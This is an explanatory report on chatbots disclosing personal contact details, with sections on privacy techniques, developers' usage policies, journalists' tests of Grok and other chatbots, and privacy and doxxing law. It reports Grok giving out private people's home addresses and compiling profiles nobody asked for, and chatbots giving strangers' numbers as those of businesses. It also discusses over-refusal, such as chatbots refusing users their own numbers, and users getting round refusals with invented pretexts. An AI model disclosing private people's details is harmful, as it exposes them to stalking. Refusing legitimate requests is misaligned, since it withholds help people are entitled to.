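Rewriting also cannot protect a detail that readers need. A notice asking people to ring Tom is useless without his phone number, whereas the post about the tram still makes sense with the tram left out.

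### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the results of an analysis rather than a way of editing text. It requires that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result only slightly. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in Marta's data, a method M satisfies the basic version of the guarantee when, for every set of possible results S:

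P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Differential privacy works by adding random noise, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, a result that had a 10 per cent chance without Marta's data can have at most about an 11 per cent chance with it. With ε = 8, the chance could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 30 per cent. Stronger privacy needs more noise, which makes the results less accurate. Xin and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the risks in their tests to some extent, but made the sanitised text much less useful.

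The guarantee covers only what the method releases. If a company trained a language model on the club newsletter with differential privacy, the model would be very unlikely to repeat Tom's phone number because of that one page. But the newsletter would still be online, and a harvester could extract the number from it directly. The model might also reveal the number if it appeared on many pages and the company had defined one person's data as one page, because removing a single page would leave the others in the training data.

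## Chatbot disclosures and developers' usage restrictions

Page owners can try to hide a phone number from software, but only a chatbot's developer can decide whether the chatbot gives it to people who ask. Developers publish rules for users, train their models to refuse some requests and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Tests since late 2025 have found large differences between chatbots in what they disclose. Chatbots have also given out the numbers of people nobody was looking for, presenting them as the numbers of shops and clinics.

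### Rules for users

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, users may not aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute other people's "private or sensitive information" without their authorisation. OpenAI also forbids inferring sensitive attributes, building facial recognition databases without consent, and using its services for threats, intimidation or harassment. The policy does not mention phone numbers, home addresses or doxxing. It also does not define "private", so someone who asked for Marta Quill's number could argue that it stopped being private when her club printed it in a newsletter.

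Anthropic's rule depends more on the law. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause in its *Provision record* from a version captured in March 2026. The clause forbids violating "privacy rights as defined by applicable privacy laws", for example by sharing personal information without consent. Anthropic has since issued a version dated 12 November 2026. Anthropic's guidance on agents is more specific. *Using agents according to our usage policy*, as archived in December 2025, bars users from having an agent monitor people's online activity without notice or consent, and from using one to compile profiles based on sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances.

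Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits using personal data "without legally-required consent" and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. The terms of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, were less detailed in December 2025. Harrison Dupré quotes their ban on "violating a person's privacy" in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, an investigation for the technology site Futurism.

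A rule that depends on legal rights or legally required consent protects people only where the law does. Harrison Dupré notes that people-search sites generally don't violate federal privacy laws in the United States. A user who has a chatbot copy an address from one of them might therefore not be breaking such a rule. The rules on tracking don't depend on the law, but looking up one address once is hardly tracking. OpenAI's rule is broader because it requires the person's authorisation, although a user might still dispute whether an address on a public website is private.

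Some customers can get exceptions. OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, including some by police and intelligence agencies, but it rules out mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain government customers under its *Usage Policy* if it considers the safeguards adequate. It says in its *Usage policy update* that it still restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring in law enforcement. These arrangements leave much of the decision to the companies, which also earn money from the contracts.

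OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, this could prohibit a researcher from asking ChatGPT for volunteers' phone numbers to test whether it discloses them. Another passage in the policy permits research and model evaluation, but that passage is about training other models, so it is unclear whether it would protect the researcher.

Developers' usage restrictions mainly govern what users do. A customer who asks a chatbot for a pharmacy's phone number breaks none of the rules, even if the chatbot replies with a stranger's number.

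### Refusals, monitoring and bans

Publishing a rule does not change how a model answers. To train a model to refuse, developers collect example requests and write or rate possible answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to favor the preferred answers. Because this only makes them more likely, a model may refuse one request and answer another that differs only in wording. Developers can also use a second model to block certain kinds of requests or answers.

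xAI's terms prohibited violations of privacy. According to Harrison Dupré, however, the model card for Grok described filters meant to reject classes of harmful requests, and the listed classes did not specifically include stalking, harassment or requests for personal information.

OpenAI also monitors how people use its services. Users who break its rules may lose access, but they can appeal. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, including attempts to violate privacy.

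Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. The total covers violations of all the company's policies, including its rules on which countries it serves, so it does not show how many of the banned users had looked for someone's address.

Bans work better against long projects than against single requests. The surveillance operators that OpenAI and Anthropic banned had used chatbots to design software or to profile people in batches, which leaves a pattern for investigators to find. A stalker may need only one answer, and will still have it after the account is banned. A banned user who opens a new account may also look like any other new customer.

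Monitoring also reduces privacy, because software, and sometimes employees, must examine users' conversations. A woman asking how to stay safe from a former partner may mention the same names, streets and workplaces as a man trying to find her. A system that flags these details could send her conversation to a reviewer.

Determined users can evade refusals, filters and bans, but these measures still matter when someone makes a direct request on impulse.

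### Requests for a named person's details

For the Futurism investigation, reporters gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Harrison Dupré reports these results:

| Grok's answer | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Current home address | 10 |
| Former home address | 7 |
| Work address | 4 |
| Details of somebody else | 12 |

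Grok also refused one request outright. The counts in the table add up to 33 without that refusal, so one name may fall into two categories, or "a dozen" may be approximate.

Grok gave the current home address for about 30 per cent of the names. If the names were a random sample, the true rate could be between about 17 and 47 per cent, but Harrison Dupré does not explain how the team chose them. The reporters needed some way to check the answers, and addresses that are easy to confirm may also be easier for a chatbot to find.

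The reporters asked only for addresses, but Grok often added current phone numbers, email addresses and the names and addresses of relatives, so a short request could produce a compiled profile. When Grok could not tell which person the reporters meant, it often listed people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then asked for more information to narrow the search. Twice it gave two such lists and asked the user to choose between them. One list contained the current address of the person the reporters had asked about.

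ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude refused similar requests, so it was possible to prevent at least the simplest disclosures. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. Earlier that week, Futurism had described another apparent disclosure by Grok on the social network X. Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* that Portnoy, a sports media founder, posted a picture of his vandalised front lawn, and Grok then appeared to reveal his exact address.

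In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. The request did not name anyone, so there was no address to find. The refusals show that the models treated the subject as sensitive, but not how they would respond to a request that named a real person.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find somebody's address. Gemini named several people-search sites and described government records that might help. ChatGPT described general kinds of sources and named ten companies when he asked for them. Both warned about harassment. Sherman acknowledges that a search engine could provide the same information, so these answers may add little risk. But they make the refusals less useful, because they give the user a list of places to look.

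Novak tested five chatbots in May 2026 by asking for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him an old address and a phone number he had used for many years but no longer had, with a warning that the number might not be current. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area.

The other four refused to give the number. Gemini suggested two email addresses that Novak had published himself. Perplexity masked his email address but readily gave his username on Signal, a private messaging app. Claude still refused after he said he had once been given the number and forgotten it. Grok recognised that he was asking for his own number, but refused even when he described a life-or-death emergency.

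The three tests used different questions:

| Test | Request | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré, December 2025 | addresses of private people | refused | refused | refused | answered nearly every request |
| Sherman, January 2026 | an unnamed person's address | refused | refused | refused | not tested |
| Novak, May 2026 | his own phone number | gave an old number | refused, gave email addresses | refused | refused |

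Grok's refusal in May suggests that xAI may have changed the chatbot. If Grok still refused only one request in 33, Novak would have had about a 3 per cent chance of being refused on his first attempt. However, Novak is a journalist and asked for a phone number rather than an address, so his single test cannot establish whether Grok now protects the kind of people whose addresses it disclosed in December. ChatGPT seemed to become less strict over the same period, although the requests it received also differed.

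A better audit would recruit several hundred volunteers who knew their current and former details. Researchers would ask each chatbot about every volunteer several times, wording the question differently each time, and record whether the chatbot searched the web. Repeating the audit after each major update would show whether a safeguard lasted.

The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes work by the doctoral student Yael Eiger with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals. The lab called the research "ongoing" in May, when the reporter Eileen Guo covered it for *MIT Technology Review*.

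### Private numbers given out as business contacts

Guo's article also described people who received many calls meant for someone else. According to Novak's account of it, one was a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

A similar case in Spain is better documented. Pérez Colomé (2026) interviewed a 39-year-old engineer, identified only as Fernando, for *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*. In August, an angry woman messaged Fernando on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot of a conversation in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, had given his number as the pharmacy's.

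Fernando received at least eight calls or messages between August and October. People asked him about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and where to get a car cleaned. When he could find out which chatbot had supplied his number, it was usually Gemini Flash. In one case it was ChatGPT, which had given his number to a Russian man looking for work as a restaurant cook.

The mistakes also exposed the people who contacted him. One woman who thought she was writing to a clinic asked him about a gynaecological laser treatment, and her message arrived with her name and photograph. Fernando blocked her, but another recipient could have kept the message or passed it on.

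Eight contacts are a minimum for the number of wrong answers, since some people may have noticed that the phone number looked wrong, or called and hung up. However, Fernando could not confirm the source in every case. The count also doesn't show how common the problem is, because most people who get a wrong call have no reason to suspect a chatbot. Fernando learned the cause only because a customer sent him a screenshot.

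### Three routes to a disclosed number

A chatbot can give out a real person's phone number because it memorised the number, found it in a web search, or attached it to the wrong person or business. These causes need different remedies, but the chatbot's answer may look the same in every case.

A model memorises a phone number when training makes those digits a likely continuation of the words before them. Repetition makes this more likely, so a number at the bottom of thousands of pages is at greater risk than one in a single newsletter. Subramani, Ghate and Diab, who counted the identifiers in the Pile again, also tested models trained on it by giving each model the text that came before an identifier. The largest model completed about 14 per cent of the identifiers exactly, and the smallest less than 3 per cent. A stranger who knows only someone's name could give a model less context than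 these tests did, so the rate for an ordinary question would probably be lower.

A model can also memorise a number imperfectly. Suppose it has learned Marta's seven-digit number well enough to get each digit right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole number right is:

0.9<sup>7</sup> = 0.48

The chance that exactly one digit is wrong is 7 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.37. The error would protect Marta, but somebody else might get her calls.

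Masking phone numbers and removing duplicate pages before training both reduce memorisation, but neither changes an already trained model. Developers can add a filter that blocks a particular number in the model's answers, but they would have to store the number to recognise it, and would usually learn about it only after a complaint.

A chatbot with live search retrieves web pages while answering, so a phone number it discloses may never have been in its training data. Novak thinks ChatGPT took his old number from a PDF of a freedom of information request he sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016. The PDF's host could black out the number, and a search company could stop listing the file. Masking the number in the training data would not help while the PDF was still available.

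The Futurism investigation also suggests that Grok found addresses through search. Sherman observes that its screenshots credit a data broker for at least some of the home addresses. If brokers supplied most of them, xAI could prevent many disclosures by excluding people-search sites from Grok's searches. That would be simpler than teaching the model to judge every request, but it would not block addresses from voter lists, court documents or club newsletters.

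A chatbot can match a number to the wrong person even when the source contains no error. ChatGPT found a real phone number that belonged to a different Matt Novak, and Grok made similar mistakes for about a dozen of the 33 names. These are record linkage errors, so deleting the number from a page that lists its owner correctly would be a poor remedy. The chatbot should instead check other details, such as a town or an employer, and decline to choose when several people fit.

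The chatbot could check that a business's number appears on the company's own website. This would have caught the wrong pharmacy number if the pharmacy had a contact page. The check would also slow down each answer and might prevent the chatbot from helping with small shops that have no website. The developer would have to decide whether occasionally giving no number is better than occasionally giving a wrong one.

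The following table shows which remedies address each route:

| Remedy | Memorised number | Number found by search | Mistaken match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the number from its source page | no | yes, unless other copies remain | only if the page caused the mistake |
| Mask numbers before training | yes, in later models | no | only if the wrong number came from training data |
| Check that the number belongs to the person or business named | no, if the number is correct | no, if the number is correct | yes |
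| Refuse requests for private people's numbers | often | often | not when the user asks for a business |

Fernando's case shows how hard it can be to trace the way a phone number reached a chatbot's answer. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives explanations from him, Google and two researchers. Google attributed the problem to a possible hallucination, meaning the model may have made up the answer. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, also thinks it may have appeared on commercial pages in the models' training data.

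José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher at Cambridge and professor in Valencia, suggests that the models could have generated it without any such page. Language models do not produce digits at random, so some combinations may appear much more often than others.

Chance does not plausibly explain the repetition. If a model generated numbers evenly from 100 million possible mobile numbers, two invented numbers would have a one in 100 million chance of matching. Yet two companies' models produced Fernando's number, and the people who contacted him were looking for unrelated businesses. Either a shared source in the models' training data or a similar tendency to produce certain digits could explain this.

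A web search for the number returned nothing, which makes a current web page a less likely source but does not rule out an old page that the companies had already copied. The companies could search their training data for the number, which outsiders cannot do. If they found it next to the name of a defunct business, masking it would help keep future models from giving it out. If it was not there, masking would not help, and the companies would need to make the chatbots check numbers before giving them out.

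Blocking Fernando's number in every answer would work whatever the cause, but it would help only one person, who had already discovered the problem, and the model might give people somebody else's number instead. He may also have legal rights against the companies under data protection law, regardless of their usage policies.

### Requests that look the same

Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, for the phone number of Daniel Marsh in Millford. One has a leaking pipe and has heard that Marsh is a good plumber. The other is a former partner whom Marsh moved there to get away from. The model cannot distinguish them from the request alone, however well its developers train it.

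Earlier messages in the conversation may give the model a good reason to refuse, for example if the user has just described their anger at an ex-partner. But someone planning harm can leave this out, and someone with an honest reason for asking may not think to explain it. Users can also easily invent explanations. Novak told Claude that he had received the number before but had forgotten it, and he told Grok that somebody's life was at stake, but neither chatbot could check these claims.

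Developers could avoid judging users' intent by limiting the kinds of information a chatbot gives out. For example, it might give out business phone numbers but never home addresses, so a user could find a plumber but not where someone lives. This rule works badly for people who work from home. If a piano tuner has a workshop at home, a customer delivering a piano needs the same address that a stalker would want.

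A better rule might be to offer the contact details that a person has chosen to publish for strangers. Gemini came close to this when it refused to give Novak's phone number but suggested email addresses that he had made public. The user could still reach him, and he could decide whether to reply. But a chatbot would have to work out who had published each detail, and the audits of web text found that this is often unclear, as with the phone number of Marta's brother, which someone else put in the newsletter.

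Refusing every request about a private person would also have drawbacks. Journalists need to contact people before publishing allegations about them, and many of those people have no press office. If a chatbot helps a reporter find a minister but not the minister's former driver, it is harder for the reporter to give the driver a chance to respond. Reporters and patient stalkers can both still use directories and search engines, so a refusal usually slows them down rather than stopping them.

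Over-refusal can also mislead people who want to check their own exposure. Four of the five chatbots refused to tell Novak his own number. Someone else might conclude from such a refusal that the chatbot could not find the number, when a reworded request or a later version of the model might produce it.

Developers could offer a separate check for this purpose. A user would enter a phone number and prove control of it by typing in a code sent to that phone. The company would then search its models' answers and web results for the number, and show the user where it appeared. The check would not reveal the number to anyone who didn't already have it. It also would not help someone check for an old number, such as the one ChatGPT gave Novak, because the code would go to the number's new owner.

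Looking up the owner of a phone number raises the same problem in reverse. When Novak asked Gemini who owned a number that he shares freely, it correctly named him. The other four chatbots refused to identify the owner. Someone who gets threatening calls might have good reason to want the caller's name, but a man who gets a missed call from a women's shelter could use the same feature to find out who had tried to reach him.

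### Licences for open-weight models

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for misuse and change the model when something goes wrong. If it releases an open-weight model, it can't do either for the copies that other people run, but it can still set conditions in the licence.

The OpenRAIL ("responsible AI") licences restrict how people may use a model. One of them, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It forbids using the model to generate or spread personally identifiable information that can be used to harm an individual. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include the same restriction.

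The clause is ambiguous about some uses of extraction. Someone who publishes a former partner's address would probably violate it, but a company that compiles a private table of plumbers' phone numbers could argue that it was copying the information rather than generating it, and that harm was unlikely. If the company later sold the table to a fraudster, a court would have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable and who was responsible.

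Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* sets similar conditions for a group of health models. It prohibits generating personally identifying information "for distribution or other harms", and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also applies to some models that other people make from Google's. A hospital could still use a model to find and remove patients' names, because the policy restricts harmful uses rather than the ability to recognise a name.

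The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for Privacy Filter, does not restrict what people use the software for. Someone who used the filter to collect phone numbers might break privacy laws but would not break the licence. ChatGPT's usage policy, however, lets OpenAI close a user's account even if no court has found that the user did anything illegal.

A licence without use limits has practical advantages. Hospitals, newspapers and small software companies can adopt a familiar licence without asking a lawyer what counts as harm. A vague restriction might therefore discourage some people who want to protect patients, but have little effect on someone who already intends to break the law. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use.

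Usage restrictions give a developer grounds for legal action, and they may also deter companies that have lawyers, customers and a reputation to lose. But the developer must first discover the breach, identify the person responsible and show that they used its model. This is difficult because a table of names and phone numbers usually looks the same whichever program produced it. If the person who extracted the data keeps the table private, the developer has nothing to investigate.

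## Privacy law and deletion requests in practice

European data protection law still applies to a phone number after someone has published it, but many American state privacy laws do not. If a company copies a person's number from a club newsletter, that person's right to object may therefore depend on which law covers them.

### Public information in European and American law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exception for personal data that is already public, so a company that scrapes it needs one of six legal bases. Scrapers rarely have people's consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". This basis requires a lawful purpose and a real need for the data, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. The company must also tell people, normally within a month, that it has their data and where the data came from. They can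 ask for a copy, object to its use, and in many cases have the data erased.

In Poland, the business information company Bisnode copied the details of several million sole traders and company officers from public registers. It emailed the roughly 90,000 people whose email addresses it had, and more than 12,000 of them, about 13 per cent, objected. For the others it only put a notice on its website, because it considered letters too expensive. In 2019 the Polish regulator fined the company about €220,000 for not informing them directly. If they had objected at the same rate as the people it emailed, there would have been hundreds of thousands more objections.

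The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. California's Consumer Privacy Act, the best-known state law, excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers government records, as well as information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe is lawfully made available to the general public" by the person concerned or by widely distributed media. Virginia's law has a very similar definition.

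Both states also treat information as public if the person gave it to someone who then made it available, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Marta could argue that she gave her number only to fellow rowers. The company could reply that the club put the newsletter on the open web without mentioning any restriction. Under the GDPR, this dispute would affect the balance of interests, but the number would be personal data either way.

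### The exemption for personal activity

The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in "a purely personal or household activity", so a person can keep friends' addresses in a notebook without telling those friends why.

In 2003, the EU's highest court interpreted the same exemption in an earlier law. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church, had published a web page giving her fellow volunteers' names, hobbies and, in some cases, phone numbers. It also mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. The court held that the exemption did not cover a page that an indefinite number of people could read, so Marta's club could not rely on the exemption for an online newsletter either.

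The exemption is more troubling when nobody publishes anything. A man who uses a language model at home to compile a profile of his former partner, and shows the profile to no one, could claim that his activity is purely personal. A court might disagree, but data protection law would still be poorly suited to stopping him, because the regulator would have to know that the profile exists. Stalking laws fit his conduct better.

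### Proposals to change the European definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Europe's data protection authorities objected to this change, and that the member states rejected it in the position they agreed in October 2026.

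Under the narrower definition, names and phone numbers would still have been personal data for almost anyone who held them. The change would have mattered more for pseudonymous writing. A company with an archive of forum posts could have argued that it had no means of finding out who a user called "lowtide" was. That argument is weaker now that Lermen and colleagues have shown that software can attempt an identification for $1 to $4.

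The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the member states' position as a simplification of the rules. The position keeps the existing definition but would make it easier to train AI on personal data, including some sensitive data, subject to safeguards. Rudl's report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), describes this as weakening data protection. In its statement *AI*, the Austrian privacy group noyb complains of "massive loopholes".

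None of this is law yet. In late October, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position, and its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

### Fines for scraping

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the web and built a search engine for faces. Several European regulators found that it had no legal basis for this:

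| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in euros add up to €95.7 million. When noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, it said that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines, and none of them had announced a payment. Clearview has no European office whose assets a regulator could seize, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines. The company challenged the British fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023 because it found that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025 and sent the case back.

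American plaintiffs got more from Clearview, though not in cash. They sued mainly under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face but does not cover names, addresses or phone numbers. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave them 23 per cent of the company, a stake then valued at about $52 million.

Some European cases concern contact details. In 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a fine of €525,000 against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, often without their knowledge. The site was fined because it had no representative in the EU, which made it hard for people to have their details removed. In December 2024 the French regulator fined KASPR €240,000. KASPR is based in France, so the regulator could reach it. The company sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details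 of people on LinkedIn, and it had collected some details that users had chosen not to show to everyone.

Regulators have also penalised websites for failing to stop scrapers. Between 2018 and 2019, scrapers used Facebook's contact search tools to match phone numbers to accounts, and the details of about 533 million users later appeared online. The Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €265 million in 2022. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that users could claim compensation for losing control of their data even if nobody had misused it, and suggested about €100 per user. Holding websites responsible doesn't require catching the scrapers, but it gives websites a reason to block harmless scrapers too.

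Twelve data protection authorities from several continents issued a joint statement in August 2023, and 16 signed a follow-up in October 2024. They stressed that privacy laws in most of their countries apply to publicly accessible personal information. They told social media companies to limit how fast visitors can open pages, watch for automated accounts and take legal action against scrapers. The statements do not create new law, and these defences do not affect someone who collects the data by downloading an old web archive.

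### Decisions on chatbot makers

Regulators have been more cautious with chatbot companies. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, finding among other things that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it.

In the same month, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. It accepted that developers can sometimes rely on legitimate interests to train on personal data, depending on factors such as whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. It also said that trained models are not always anonymous. If someone can extract Marta's number from a model with reasonable effort, data protection law may apply to the model itself.

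In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts. In a preliminary ruling, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and noted that users could object. The GDPR therefore does not forbid training on public text, but it gives people in Europe more ways to resist it than most Americans have.

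### American rulings on scraping public pages

American courts have mostly treated scraping as a dispute between companies. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn tried to stop hiQ from copying members' public profiles, which hiQ used to predict which employees might leave their jobs. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the main federal law against computer hacking.

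LinkedIn had also cited its members' privacy, noting that more than 50 million of them had chosen not to announce changes to their profiles. An employee might use this setting to keep the boss from noticing a new CV. The court thought people had little expectation of privacy in public profiles, and it gave more weight to hiQ's likely collapse. LinkedIn eventually won on another ground, because hiQ had broken the site's user agreement.

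A breach-of-contract claim does not help against a scraper that never logs in. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms for Facebook and Instagram did not prohibit Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, from collecting public pages while logged out. The people described on the pages were not parties to the Meta or LinkedIn cases. Even if both companies had won on every point, they could have licensed the same profiles to someone else.

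### California's deletion platform

California has gone further than most states in regulating data brokers, companies that sell personal data about people who are not their customers. Its Delete Act requires brokers to register with the state each year. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all registered brokers through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), and since 1 August brokers have had to act on these requests.

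A user proves that they live in California, then enters details such as their name, email address and phone number. The platform hashes each detail, which means turning it into a scrambled code. Brokers hash their own records in the same way and look for matching codes. They must repeat the check every 45 days, because they may buy the same information again after deleting it.

Hashes match only if the original details are the same. If a broker lists Marta under an old email address that she did not enter, her request will not match that record. The *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, advises that adding more identifiers improves the chance of a match.

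More than 300,000 people had signed up for California's deletion platform by mid-July, according to ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). CalPrivacy reported over 550,000 by the start of October, and said that 99 per cent of users had had information deleted by at least one broker and 70 per cent by 100 or more. *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the platform had more than 600,000 users by 24 November, with an average of over 200 deletions each. Those users make up about 1.5 per cent of California's population.

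These numbers are impressive for a system that had been deleting records for less than four months. But Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, a blog post for a company that sells a privacy app, that they come from the brokers. For each request, a broker reports that it deleted a record, opted the person out of sale, found the record exempt or found no record. It reports a deletion the same way whether it held a full profile or only an email address. Brokers may also leave copies in backups until they next use those backups.

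A more serious gap is that brokers need not delete information from public records, as CalPrivacy confirms. A people-search site could therefore report a deletion after removing Marta's email address, yet keep selling a home address that it got from a property register. That deletion would count the same in the average as an advertising company deleting her shopping habits. The 200 deletions therefore do not show how much harder it has become for a stranger to find where somebody lives.

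From 2028, brokers must have an outside audit every three years, and in November the agency began formal rulemaking on the details of these audits. Meanwhile, in The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), journalists Colin Lecher and Mohamed Al Elew asked residents to request their files from large brokers before the August deadline and again afterwards. Comparing the two sets of files should reveal records that survived a reported deletion, as long as brokers answer the second request honestly. Searching people-search sites for the volunteers' addresses would avoid relying on the brokers' answers.

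Some brokers have made deletion difficult. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, recalls that reporters found 35 brokers using code to keep their deletion pages out of Google's results. The agency CalPrivacy says in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that some brokers have given false information when registering. Registrations must state, for example, whether a broker shared data with developers of generative AI in the past year. An error can cost a broker $200 for each day it stays in the registry.

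Penalties for data brokers vary widely. A broker in Virginia agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That is $200 a day for 182 days, which a profitable company might treat as a cost of business. Ignoring deletion requests is far riskier because the $200 daily penalty applies to each request. A broker that ignored 600,000 requests would in theory owe $120 million a day.

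A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will also require businesses in general to delete, on request, information they got from somebody else, which they have not had to do until now (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026). They may keep a short list of people who have asked, so that they can recognise and discard the same details if they buy them again. The law still exempts publicly available information.

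### Paid removal services

People elsewhere can write to each site themselves or pay a company to do it. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested seven such services in a 2024 study called *Data Defense*. It signed up 28 volunteers, four for each service, and had opt-out requests made by hand for another four people. It then searched 13 people-search sites for everyone's details after one week, one month and four months.

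Before the test, they found 332 listings for the 28 people with a paid service. Only 117 of these, or 35 per cent, had gone after four months. The results for each approach varied widely:

| Method | Listings removed within four months |
|---|---|
| Requests made by hand | 70% |
| Best paid service | 68% |
| Second-best paid service | 65% |
| All seven paid services together | 35% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The second-best service cost about $20 a year, and the best about $250. Each method had only four people, so the small differences among the top services could easily be due to chance. The gap between the best services and the average is harder to attribute to chance.

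The 332 listings average nearly 12 per person, and almost eight per person remained after the removals. Even removing 70 per cent would leave between three and four, and a stalker needs only one. Removal therefore helps most against people who give up after checking one or two sites.

AI agents may make removal cheaper. Indicator (2026), a publication about online deception, describes free instructions meant to let an agent remove a person's listings from people-search sites without a paid service. Agents are suited to filling in forms, but somebody would have to repeat the Consumer Reports test with an agent to learn whether it does better than the paid services. The person would also have to trust the agent with the details they want removed.

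### Laws shielding officials' addresses

In July 2020, a lawyer with a grievance went to the New Jersey home of federal judge Esther Salas and killed her son Daniel. He had found the address on people-search sites. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law later that year, and more than a dozen states now have similar laws. Congress passed one for federal judges in 2022.

New Jersey's law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and some others demand that a website or company stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. A recipient that doesn't comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 for each violation. A broker that ignored valid demands from 10,000 officers would owe at least $10 million. Someone hiding from a violent former partner has no such right under this law unless they belong to one of the protected groups.

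West Virginia's version did not require officials to make a demand before suing, which led to its downfall:

| | New Jersey | West Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Must the official first ask for removal? | yes | no |
| Must the official prove knowledge or fault? | no | no |
| Damages for each violation | at least $1,000 | up to $1,000 |
| Outcome so far | challenge before a federal appeals court | struck down |

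The West Virginia law prohibited disclosing a covered official's "home address or unpublished home or personal telephone number" where a reasonable person would expect harassment or harm (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses*, 2025). A retired police officer and others sued several people-search companies under it. In August 2025 a federal judge held that the law violated the First Amendment. The judge applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, because the law restricted truthful speech based on its content (Troutman, *West Virginia's Daniel's Law Held Facially Unconstitutional*, 2025). To pass, a law must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. This one failed because a publisher could owe damages without any warning and without knowing that the address belonged to an official.

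The officer appealed, arguing that the law covered only speech "integral" to criminal conduct and should not face that test (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Law Officer Urges 4th Circ. To Uphold W.Va. Privacy Law*). The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected the appeal on 27 October 2026. The judges considered the statute notably different from other states' versions, so some of those may survive despite the ruling (Smalley, 2026, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*).

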